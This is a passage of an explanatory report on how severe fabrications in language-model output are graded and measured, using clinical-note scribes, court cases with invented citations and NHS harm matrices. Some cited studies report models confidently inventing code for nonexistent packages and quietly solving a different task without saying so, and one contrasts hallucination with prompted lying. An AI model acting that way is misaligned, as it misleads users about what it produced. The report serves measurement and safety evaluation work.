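# How catastrophic fabrications in language-model output are graded and measured

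## What a severe fabrication is and why error rates alone do not show it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Likely sentences can be false, and models sometimes present made-up information as fact, which researchers usually call hallucination. Often this does little damage, as when a model gives the wrong year for a book, but in 2025 a court disciplined lawyers whose briefs cited case law that a model had invented. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) includes this case among its examples. Standard benchmarks measure how often models hallucinate. A smaller body of work, which is the subject of this report, grades how bad each hallucination is and estimates how often the worst ones occur.

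For example, an AI scribe might record a medical consultation, use a language model to draft the doctor's note from the transcript, and make three mistakes. The draft gives the wrong name for the clinic. It lists a family history of asthma, which nobody mentioned and which the family does not have. It also says "no known drug allergies", although the patient told the doctor that she is allergic to penicillin. A receptionist can correct the clinic's name. The asthma entry might mislead a later doctor for a while. The allergy entry could kill the patient if a colleague trusts it and prescribes penicillin.

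### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication here means a statement that a model presents as fact without support from either its source material or the real world. All three mistakes in the note qualify. Hallucination is a broader and looser term, and Norman and colleagues note that researchers have never agreed on one definition of it. Their own covers any statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. The condition about qualifying language is sensible because a doctor who reads "family history of asthma" has no reason to ask about it, as she would if the note said "Possible family history of asthma, please confirm".

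Some studies of AI scribes report hallucination rates of around 1 to 3 percent, but these rates may not be comparable because researchers define hallucination differently. According to *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of these products, some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

Many false statements are not fabrications. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. Similarly, a patient might misremember her dose and tell the doctor 50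 mg when her tablets are 100 mg. A model's note that records 50 mg would be false and might harm her, but it would not be a fabrication, because the model took the figure from what she said.

An answer can also be a hallucination without being a fabrication. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the answer departs from the document. It is not a fabrication under the definition above, because the Games did take place in Paris.

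An omission is a relevant fact that the model leaves out. Leaving the allergy section out of the draft note could be dangerous, but a careful reader can notice the gap and ask about it. To find omissions, a checker starts from the transcript and looks for each relevant fact in the note, which is the reverse of checking for fabrications. For this reason, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of model-written notes, counts omissions separately.

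Researchers commonly divide hallucinations by their relation to the source. One that contradicts the source is usually called intrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out. In the consultation note, the clinic's name and the allergy line are intrinsic because they contradict what the doctor and patient said, and the asthma is extrinsic because it was added.

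Definitions of these labels vary. Bang and colleagues define "extrinsic" relative to the model's training data and use "intrinsic" both for content that contradicts the input and for content the input does not support, so the asthma could arguably go under either label. This hardly matters for grading harm, because the labels do not track harm; the most trivial line in the note and the most dangerous one are both contradictions.

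Fabrication also differs from deliberate deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses an established definition of lying, in which the speaker states something it believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it as true. A fabrication requires neither the belief nor the intention. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) expresses the difference as two probabilities. The probability of hallucination is the chance of a false answer to a simple factual question under ordinary conditions. The probability of lying is the chance of a false answer when the prompt gives the model a reason to mislead, for instance by casting it as a salesperson told to sell a product at any cost, though the false answer could be worded identically in both conditions.

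A reader can therefore rarely tell the two apart from the text alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Someone comparing a note with a transcript nearly always lacks that insight. She can still grade how bad the statement is, because penicillin is equally dangerous to the patient whatever led the model to write the line.

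### How a plain error rate treats the note

The usual way to measure hallucination is to split, check and count. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, built a benchmark of 10,923 prompts across nine tasks on this plan. A program first breaks each response into atomic facts, meaning single statements that someone could check on their own. A verifier then compares each one with a source that suits the task. If the model has written code, the verifier looks up every imported software package in the Python Package Index; if it has listed references, the verifier searches for the titles in Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of papers; if it has summarised an article, a second language model decides whether the article supports each statement. The hallucination score of a response *y* is then

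f(y) = (number of unsupported facts in y) / (number of facts in y)

and a model's overall score is the average of f over the prompts that it did not decline to answer. The models in the study, GPT-4 and Llama 3 among them, are long out of date, but the procedure carries over to any model.

Suppose the consultation note splits into 20 claims, of which 3 are wrong. Its score is 3/20, or 0.15. If the doctor corrects one mistake before she files the note, the score drops to 2/20, or 0.10, whether she corrects the clinic's name or the allergy line. But if she corrects only the clinic's name, the allergy error stays in the note and could still kill the patient.

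Real evaluations contain the same mixture. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study with simulated medication histories, found 46 errors in 2,160 data points, about 2 percent. Nine were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies". The allergy error adds no more to the 2 percent rate than a single wrong date of birth does.

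Ravichander and colleagues also sorted errors into three types by where they seem to come from. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data but the model still got it wrong. In Type B, the training data contained the false fact, or a true one that the model took out of context. In Type C, neither the correct nor the incorrect fact was in the training data, and the model over-generalised. The paper uses "fabrication" only for Type C, which is narrower than the use here. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was commonly in the training text, which made these errors Type A. Nonexistent software packages were often Type B. Of the 29 package names one model invented, 21 appeared in a large public corpus of web text that stood in for its training data.

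Classifying errors by cause helps someone who wants to repair a model, because bad training data and bad recall call for different repairs. But errors of the same type can differ widely in harm. An invented package name may crash a script, or it may open a security hole if an attacker has published malicious code under that name. For tasks where the model works from a given text, Ravichander and colleagues add another cause, inferences that the text does not support. All three mistakes in the consultation note would probably be classified under this one cause.

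There is some evidence that severe errors do not always make up the same share of all errors. If they did, a model with half the error rate would also have half the severe errors, and the plain error rate would be a decent stand-in for the rate of severe ones. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Zstate AI, tested four models by having each transcribe 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics three times. It sorted the fabrications into three tiers by the kind of entry: medications, other clinical details, and administrative details such as the prescriber's registration. It also kept the older flat rate, which treats every wrongly filled field alike.

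| Model | Flat rate | Medication fabrications | Clinical | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.75% | 446 | 595 | 325 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.91% | 600 | 790 | 381 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.75% | 530 | 833 | 474 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.38% | 549 | 892 | 770 |

GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 have nearly the same flat rate, but GPT-5.6 produced about a third more medication fabrications. It also produced more of them than Claude Opus 5, whose flat rate is nearly twice as high. A hospital that chose GPT-5.6 over Claude Opus 5 for its lower flat rate would get fewer errors overall but more in the tier that Somil and colleagues describe as able to harm a patient directly.

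The table's columns cannot be derived from one another, because the flat rate counts single fields while the tiers count whole invented entries. The tiers are also assigned by the kind of field, and nobody judged the errors individually. In most of the medication fabrications, the drug was on the page but the model gave the wrong active ingredient, which it had to infer from the brand name. Some of these errors would be dangerous, but presumably not all. The figures are therefore good evidence that the flat rate and the count in the riskiest tier can rank models differently, but poor evidence of how many patients would be harmed.

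Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, approaches the question with a graded scale. He took the answers of 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to a set of 10,000 questions, many of them designed to provoke invention, and had other language models score each answer from 0, for correct, to 4, for confident fabrication. He then borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes, the Gutenberg–Richter relation:

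log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

Here N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a depends on the total number of errors, and b measures how quickly N falls as m rises. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 0.586, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. On the fitted lines, each extra point of severity divides N by about 4.5 (10 to the power 0.655) for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's errors in the fitted range lies near the top.

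This pair of models illustrates the point clearly, but the measurements are somewhat shaky. Pairs of judges agreed only weakly on individual answers (0.374 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and Wang reports that b hardly correlates across models with a simpler measure, the proportion of errors that score 3 or more. The general point follows from the arithmetic in the note, so it does not depend on these two models. It is less certain how much real models with equal error rates differ in severity.

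### The terms of the measurement

Severity is how bad a single error is by the measure a given scale uses, regardless of how often such errors occur. On a scale of harm to the patient, the allergy line ranks highest and the clinic's name lowest, and "severe" means in the top level or levels. Because scales use different measures, the term is clear only when the measure is stated. Ravichander and colleagues, in the part of their study on texts that models had simplified, called an added statement severe if it introduced a new idea, and 93.8 percent of the additions in their sample did. By that standard, the invented asthma is severe even if no doctor ever acts on it.

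The unit of grading is whatever receives one grade: a claim, a sentence, a response or a whole deployment. If the unit is the claim, the consultation note gets 20 grades, one of them severe, so the severe rate is 5 percent. If the unit is the whole note, it gets one severe grade, so the rate is 100 percent. Readers therefore can't interpret a severe rate without knowing the unit.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, and 10 contain a mistake as bad as the allergy line. The prevalence, the true share of units that contain a severe fabrication, is 1 percent. A rater (a person who grades) or a judge (a language model that grades) reviews all the notes and flags those that look severe. If the grader flags 8 of the 10 severe notes, its sensitivity, the share of truly severe cases it catches, is 80 percent. If it also flags 20 of the other 990, perhaps because a wrong clinic name looked alarming,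 its false-positive rate, the share of non-severe cases it wrongly flags, is about 2 percent. Precision, the share of flagged notes that are truly severe, is 8 out of 28, or 29 percent, and it falls as severe cases become rarer. In practice, evaluators don't know in advance how many notes are severe or which ones. They see only the 28 flags, and they can estimate the prevalence from these only if they have measured how often the grader misses severe cases and how often it wrongly flags others.

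Evaluators grade and measure fabrications in a fairly fixed order. They decide what the scale should measure, define its levels and where the top one begins, and then set numerical boundaries and weights. People grade a set of outputs, and language models grade many more after someone has checked their grades against the human ones. Because a random sample may contain almost no severe cases, evaluators search for them deliberately, then correct the estimated rate for that targeted search. They report the rate and its uncertainty to whoever must decide whether the rate is acceptable.

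## Choosing what the scale measures: falsity, confidence or harm

Two careful graders can disagree about the worst mistake in a consultation note because "worst" can mean several things. Existing scales rank fabrications by how far they are from the truth, how specifically and confidently they are stated, how hard they are to notice, or how much harm they would do if someone acted on them. These criteria often rank the same fabrications differently, so an evaluator has to choose one before defining the scale's levels.

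### Distance from the truth

A New York court ranked errors roughly by distance from the truth in 2026, after a lawyer filed two briefs that cited nonexistent cases. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's reasoning. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein called a citation fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location she cited and had nothing to do with her point. He left out citations that gave the wrong page or name for a real, relevant case. He also left out real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called these "grossly misleading". He sanctioned her $2,500.

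A scale of falsity for citations in a legal brief runs from a wrong page number, through a real case that the lawyer misdescribed, to a case that does not exist. A grader needs only the brief and a law library to apply it. But a misdescribed case could easily do more damage than an invented one, because a clerk who looks it up finds a real decision on the right topic and may stop there. If the case is invented, the clerk finds nothing and becomes suspicious.

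### Confidence and specificity

Wang's scale from 0 to 4 has confident fabrication at the top, so it mixes falsity with confidence. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by making every specific answer false. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and generated 600 images that each lacked the detail the models were asked about, such as a badge with an unreadable name or a clock without hands. They asked three open-weight models about each image five times, in increasingly forceful wording. In the mildest wording, they asked whether the name was clearly visible, and in the harshest they demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". This gave 3,000 responses per model, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5. The clock answers below are illustrations.

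| Score | Kind of response | Possible answer about an unreadable clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses to give the detail | "I can't read the time." |
| 2 | Describes the scene without the detail | "This is a wall clock in an office." |
| 3 | Gives a vague, partial or hedged guess | "It seems to be around three." |
| 4 | States one specific value confidently | "The time is 3:13." |
| 5 | Gives an elaborate or structured invention | A full date and time in the format the prompt demanded |

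Scores of 1 and 2 do not count as hallucinations. The judge received the prompt, the response and a statement that the detail was missing or illegible, but not the images. This is reasonable here because the right answer is the same for every image, so the judge only has to grade the wording. It would not work for the consultation note, where a true line and an invented one can sound equally confident.

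For all three models, average severity rose markedly between the mildest prompt and the next one, but it did not keep rising as the prompts got harsher. One model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, peaked at the fourth prompt and fell at the harshest. These averages are hard to interpret because they include refusals. A model that gives five refusals scoring 1 and five inventions scoring 4 averages 2.5. A model that gives nine refusals and one invention scoring 5 averages only 1.4, even though its invention is more severe. An evaluator who wants to know how bad the inventions are should average over the inventions alone and report their frequency separately.

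The scale also doesn't account for what the missing detail is used for. A confident misreading of a name badge scores 4, and so would a confident misreading of the dose on a medicine bottle. Confidence affects harm, since a hedge prompts the reader to check, but it is only one factor.

### How hard the error is to notice

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) proposes ranking hallucinations in code as more severe the harder they are to detect and fix. The researchers wrote 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy as worded. Some name a software package that does not exist, and others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Seventeen open-weight models responded with invented or ungrounded code 54 percent of the time and refused 31 percent of the time. When asked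 about a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models hallucinated. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a set of options and a security tip for it.

Dasu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by how the model behaved, and separately by whether the code would run.

| Behaviour | Share of hallucinations | Share of these that would run |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication: complete code with no warning | 66% | 31% |
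| Hedged compliance: a warning, then the code anyway | 19% | 59% |
| Task substitution: code that quietly solves a different problem | 13% | 88% |
| Degenerate output: placeholders, repetition or no answer | 1.5% | 15% |

The study ranks confident fabrication as the most severe behaviour because the user gets no signal that anything is wrong. It was also the most common behaviour for every model. Overall, it made up about 66 percent of hallucinations and somewhat more than a third of all responses to impossible requests. The 66 percent figure is approximate because the language model that judged the responses agreed with a human labeller on only 67 percent of the behaviour labels.

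The ranking does not fit its own criterion very well. Most confident fabrications would cause an error as soon as a developer tried to install, import or compile something, alerting her to the problem. Task substitution usually runs without errors, and Dasu and colleagues call it the hardest behaviour to catch. Confident fabrication ranks highest if only warnings in the model's text count as signals, but task substitution probably belongs above it if failed installations count too.

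Ranking by harm would change the order again. Dasu and colleagues treat code that runs but makes a false claim as more severe than code that calls a nonexistent package, because the missing package is easier to detect. But they also point out that the missing packages are the ones that create a security risk, because an attacker can register the invented name. The installation then succeeds, so the user no longer sees the failure that would usually reveal the error.

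### What users perceive

Other researchers ask users directly. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, built a questionnaire of ten statements that a person rates after using a chatbot, from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". The statements cover five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. Each topic has one favourable statement, with rating *p*, and one unfavourable statement, with rating *n*. The score for a topic is

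s = (p − n) / 4

and the overall score is the mean of the five, so it lies between −1 and 1, with higher scores for systems that seem more reliable. Suppose a user agrees (+1) that the response was factually reliable and strongly disagrees (−2) that the model often generated false information. Her score for factual accuracy is (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75.

In the validation study, 193 people each tried two chatbots and wrote their own questions, including trick questions about people or events that do not exist. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for deceptive presentation. In 43.8 percent of the 386 evaluations, the user agreed that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way. The ten items had high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87), which is good evidence that they measure some common impression.

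That impression is perceived reliability, which Müller and colleagues say they have not yet compared with any objective measure of hallucination. A user cannot report an error that she does not notice. A doctor who spots the wrong clinic name but misses an error in the allergy line may lower the scribe's rating only for the trivial mistake. The questionnaire can show whether people trust a system and why, but it cannot grade the severity of individual fabrications. The best-hidden errors lower its score the least, which is the reverse of how Dasu and colleagues treat them.

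### The consultation note on each basis

The order of the three mistakes in the consultation note depends on the basis:

| Basis | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the transcript | Asthma | Allergy | Clinic name |
| Confidence and specificity | Clinic name | Asthma | Allergy |
| Difficulty of noticing | Asthma | Allergy | Clinic name |
| Harm if someone acts on it | Allergy | Asthma | Clinic name |

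The first row follows Judge Gorenstein's approach. Nothing in the conversation corresponds to the asthma, so it is like a nonexistent court case. The allergy line misreports something the patient said, and the clinic is real but has the wrong name. If the grader uses a different rule about distance, in which contradicting the source is worse than adding to it, the allergy line moves to the top and the asthma to the bottom.

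All three would probably score 4 for confidence on the scale in *Tone Matters*, since the note states each of them flatly. The row ranks the tied items by specificity. A clinic's name identifies a single place, "asthma" names a condition but not the relative who had it, and "no known drug allergies" names no drug. The allergy statement therefore ranks last, although it is the most dangerous line in the note.

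The order for noticing assumes the reader is the doctor who saw the patient. She knows where she works, and she may remember hearing about penicillin. To catch the asthma, she would have to remember that nobody mentioned it, which is harder. A colleague who wasn't in the room and reads the note a month later might catch only the clinic name. Only the last row puts the allergy line first.

The choice of basis affects what a reported severe rate means. An evaluator who calls the worst of the three errors "severe" will find one severe error among the 20 claims, or 5 percent, on any basis. But that error is the asthma on two of the bases, the clinic name on another and the allergy on the last. Two products could therefore report the same severe rate even if one endangers patients and the other misspells addresses.

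### Potential and realised harm

An evaluator who ranks errors by harm still has to choose between potential harm, which an error could cause if nobody corrected it, and realised harm, which it did cause. Invented citations in court filings illustrate the difference well because courts often record both the error and its consequences.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026). New cases may be slowing down. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar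 Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's finding that the number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The collection covers only errors that somebody caught, so it cannot show how often models invent citations or how many invented citations went undetected.

One of the harshest outcomes came in a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, which Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes. A defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. The court ordered him to explain, and his response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed a further brief that cited another invented case. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck his client's filings and entered default judgment against the client, who lost without a decision on the merits.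 In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Other courts have punished similar fabrications far more lightly. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana injury case in which a judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted at least part of the motion. According to The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*, an Illinois bankruptcy court imposed a $5,500 sanction for a brief that cited four nonexistent cases, and a South Carolina court ordered only further training. In Canada, 42 percent of 284 decisions on problematic AI use ended in a warning, 35 percent in no recorded sanction and 23 percent in a severe one, according to *Jurisprudence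 inventée par l'IA* (2026) in the Quebec legal publication Droit-inc.

The text of the fabrications explains little of this spread. The deciding factor in *Flycatcher* was that the lawyer kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. If he had withdrawn the brief at the first warning, the same 14 citations would probably have harmed his client much less. Sanctions are also an imperfect record of harm, because judges use them to punish conduct. Judge Failla reduced the fee portion of the award by 10 percent, largely because the lawyer worked alone and had limited means, which are unrelated to the damage he caused. Some harm also occurs when nobody is punished. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in The Straits Times, lists the time and money wasted by the court and the opposing party, and the possible damage to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

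A fabrication can also have high potential harm but little realised harm. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal. If the judges had believed the testimony, it could have affected whether the conviction stood. Grading by realised harm would rate this incident as minor because the court caught the fabrication, and would give an evaluator no information about the harm a similar one might do.

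Potential harm is usually the better choice for testing a model. The test often takes place before anyone has used the output, so there is no realised harm to grade. But potential harm should not be mistaken for a forecast. Suppose a scribe writes a false "no known drug allergies" in 100 notes. Doctors correct 60 of them before filing, and 1 in 20 of the remaining patients later receives the drug she is allergic to. Then

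100 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 2

patients receive the wrong drug. All 100 errors deserve the same grade for potential harm. The other two factors, how often doctors miss the error and how often someone acts on it, belong to the clinic, and the evaluator has to measure them there.

### The argument over grading by harm

The main reason to grade by harm is that it matches the decisions people make with the results. A hospital choosing a scribe wants to know which product is less likely to injure patients. A scale of falsity would rank the asthma error worst, and a scale of specificity would rank the clinic name worst. These scales also give developers poor incentives. A developer could improve a specificity score by making the scribe write "a local clinic" instead of the wrong name, without making any patient safer. With a harm scale, the easiest way to improve the score is to fix the allergy line, which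 is what the hospital would want.

The main objection to grading by harm is that harm does not depend on the text alone. Müller and colleagues argue that the usual categories of hallucination describe how an output relates to a reference, whereas harm depends on how it relates to the reader. A hedged falsehood that one user notices and ignores can get the same label as a confident one that another user acts on. Graders often have only the text and the source, so they do not know whether the patient will ever need an antibiotic, whether the next doctor will ask about allergies again, or whether an attacker has registered the name of an invented package. An attacker could register that name overnight, which would change the harm without changing the text.

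An evaluator can answer much of this objection by fixing the setting in the instructions. She might tell graders to assume that the note goes into a hospital record, that a doctor who has never met the patient relies on it, and that nobody corrects it. Graders then don't need to guess who the reader is, and if they disagree, they are disagreeing about the same situation. But the grades hold only for that setting. If a physiotherapy practice that never prescribes drugs wants to use the results, someone has to reconsider the allergy line.

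Even when the setting is fixed, graders must decide how far to follow a chain of events. A wrong clinic name could lead to a death if a laboratory sends an urgent result to the wrong address, nobody reads it, and the patient goes untreated. If graders reason like this, they will rate nearly every error as catastrophic, and the scale will no longer separate serious errors from minor ones. It helps to ask graders for the worst outcome that is reasonably likely rather than the worst conceivable one, although they will still disagree about what is reasonably likely.

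The alternatives also depend on the reader more than they seem to. How hard an error is to notice depends on who is reading, as the example of the doctor and her colleague shows, and confidence matters mostly because of its effect on the reader. Distance from the source comes closest to something a grader can establish from the documents alone, but by that measure a mischaracterised case counts for less than an invented one, even though any clerk could expose the invented one.

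When a product has a known use, harm in a stated setting is the best basis for severity, and confidence and difficulty of noticing are worth recording in separate columns. If a clinic later adds a second check on every note, it can use the column on noticing to estimate which errors the check will catch, without regrading the notes. A single combined score would not allow this. A general test with no particular user, like the one with unreadable clocks, does not specify why someone needs the time. A harm grade would therefore be a guess, and it is more honest to grade confidence and label it as such.

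## Writing the levels and deciding where catastrophic begins

An evaluator who grades by harm has to divide it into levels and define each one. She can usually borrow a hospital's scale, because hospitals were grading the harm from accidents and faulty software long before they had language models. But the scale's labels may not mean what readers expect, and it may be designed for something other than a single model output. Both problems arise in the clinical-note study by Asgari and colleagues, who described it in 2025 as the largest manual evaluation of model-written clinical notes so far.

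### How the study sorted its errors

Asgari and colleagues used GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, to write doctors' notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock primary-care appointments. They ran 18 experiments on 25 transcripts each, which gave 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Most experiments changed the prompt or the workflow, but in one, clinicians wrote the notes themselves for comparison. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Each new experiment reused its baseline's transcripts, so the 450 notes cover far fewer than 450 consultations.

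Fifty doctors received some training and were paid £5 for each note they checked. Two of them read each note and marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also checked the transcript for information missing from the note. They called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. If the two disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

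| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm if nobody corrects them. This is true of individual errors, since a hallucination was about 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital concerned about total harm should worry about omissions at least as much.

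The study divides hallucinations into four types and uses "fabrication" only for information with no basis in the transcript, which accounted for 82 of the 191 hallucinations. Another 56 were negations, in which the note denies a clinically relevant fact. The remaining 53 either mixed up unrelated topics or gave a condition a cause that nobody had mentioned. The false allergy line in the consultation note from earlier sections would be a negation. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most concerning type because a reader who wasn't at the consultation may not be able to tell which version is true.

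These totals pool 18 set-ups of very different quality, so they do not describe any single product. One experimental workflow produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations.

### The harm table and its origin

Two of the study's authors then assessed how much harm the 84 major hallucinations could do. They used a table with five levels: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. The article prints it as a long list, but its logic is easier to see with one row for each degree of harm:

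| Harm to each patient | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |
| Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Severe injury or incapacity with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery | Major | Catastrophic |

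In every row, the level rises by exactly one when the harm extends from one patient to several. If the rows are numbered 1 to 4 from the top, and the levels 1 to 5 from minor to catastrophic, then

level = row + 1 if the error harms several patients, and level = row otherwise

so an error that harms one patient can never score above 4, however badly it harms her.

Asgari and colleagues say that medical-device protocols inspired their approach, and they cite two international standards. But the wording of their levels matches the table that English hospitals use to assess health software. The *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) of the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys mental health trust (TEWV) contains the same five levels with nearly identical definitions, under the name Clinical Safety Standards risk matrix. A safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* has almost the same table.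 The levels probably came from this practice, directly or through another document.

The practice is based on two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. The current edition of DCB0129, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), widened the standard to include medical devices. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must run a proportionate risk-management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Oskrochi of University College London explains that NHS organisations must not buy a digital health product without DCB0129 assurance. When he began a study to count the products that had this assurance, there was no public data on the number.

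Manufacturers have some freedom in how they comply, because each standard has a mandatory specification and separate guidance that suggests ways of meeting it, according to BSMHFT's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023), from a Birmingham mental health trust. The NHS also has other scales. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from another trust, has five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Its second level is "minor", which is the lowest level in the table above. NHS England's consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, so the requirements may change.

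Asgari and colleagues chart the severity of risk from the 84 major hallucinations, but the article's text gives no count for any of the five levels. An error that could kill a patient would almost always change the diagnosis or treatment, so nearly all such errors should be among the 84. That means at most about 0.65 percent of the sentences (84 of 12,999) could have been fatal, or up to 19 percent of the notes if each error was in a different note. The true figures could be far lower, because many changes to treatment are harmless.

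### Two meanings of "major"

The study uses "major" in two senses. For the doctors who checked the notes, a major error was one that could change diagnosis or management. In the harm table, "major" covers a specific range of outcomes, including a patient's death. Suppose a scribe invents a follow-up appointment. This changes the patient's management, so the doctors would mark it as a major hallucination, but the likely result is a wasted journey, which is a minor harm in the table.

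The study classed 44 percent of hallucinations as major, meaning only that they might have affected what a doctor did. A reader could easily assume that "major" meant they might kill or permanently injure someone.

Only the hallucinations that the doctors labelled major went on to the harm assessment, so the other 107 received no harm level. Most of these were presumably trivial, but an error can cause harm without changing treatment. If a note wrongly records that a patient drinks heavily, her doctor might do nothing about it, and she might still be badly upset when she reads it. The harm table has levels for psychological trauma, but an error like this would never be assessed against them.

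The ambiguity also weakens one of the study's main claims. Asgari and colleagues report in the abstract that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-taking. The human figures, about 1 error and 4 omissions per note, come from earlier research that they say did not assess the effect on patient safety. These figures therefore appear to include errors of every severity, so a count of only major errors would be expected to be lower. If both studies defined errors in the same way, a fairer comparison would use all the errors in the 450 notes, which come to about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. By that measure, the model's notes had fewer false statements than the human ones but nearly as many omissions.

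An evaluator can avoid this by using separate labels for the filter, such as "could affect care" and "could not affect care", and keeping the severity labels for the harm scale. She should also grade a random sample of the errors the filter removes, to check that they are harmless.

### One death or several

Under the NHS table, a false allergy line that kills one patient is a major harm, not a catastrophic one. Severe injuries to two patients, each with a slow recovery, count as catastrophic even if both survive. This ranking looks strange when the table is applied to single notes, but it makes more sense for the table's usual purpose.

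Under DCB0160, a hospital keeps a hazard log rather than grading individual outputs. TEWV defines the log as a structured list of scenarios that could harm someone, with the causes of each and the measures that control it. An entry might be "the system displays the wrong allergy status". That scenario could affect every patient whose record the system displays, so it is reasonable to ask whether it would harm one patient or many. Asgari and colleagues applied the table to errors that doctors had found one sentence at a time, and a sentence in a consultation note usually concerns one patient.

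If graders consider each note alone, almost nothing can reach the top level, so a product could report a catastrophic rate of zero even if it regularly wrote notes that could kill. Exceptions include a note that wrongly clears a patient of tuberculosis, who could then infect other people, and a note that omits a bus driver's seizures, which could put his passengers at risk. Documents with many readers are a more common exception. If a model invents a dose in a protocol for a whole ward, that one sentence could injure dozens of patients.

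The other way to reach the top level is repetition. Suppose a scribe writes "no known drug allergies" whenever a patient calls her penicillin by its brand name. This is a major harm at worst in any one note, but the error will recur wherever the same model and prompt are used. Asgari and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so the same transcript would tend to produce the same error each time.

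The number of repetitions matters a great deal. On the figures in the previous section, each false note has a 2 percent chance of leading to a wrong prescription. If *n* notes contain the fault, each for a different patient, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least two patients receive the drug is

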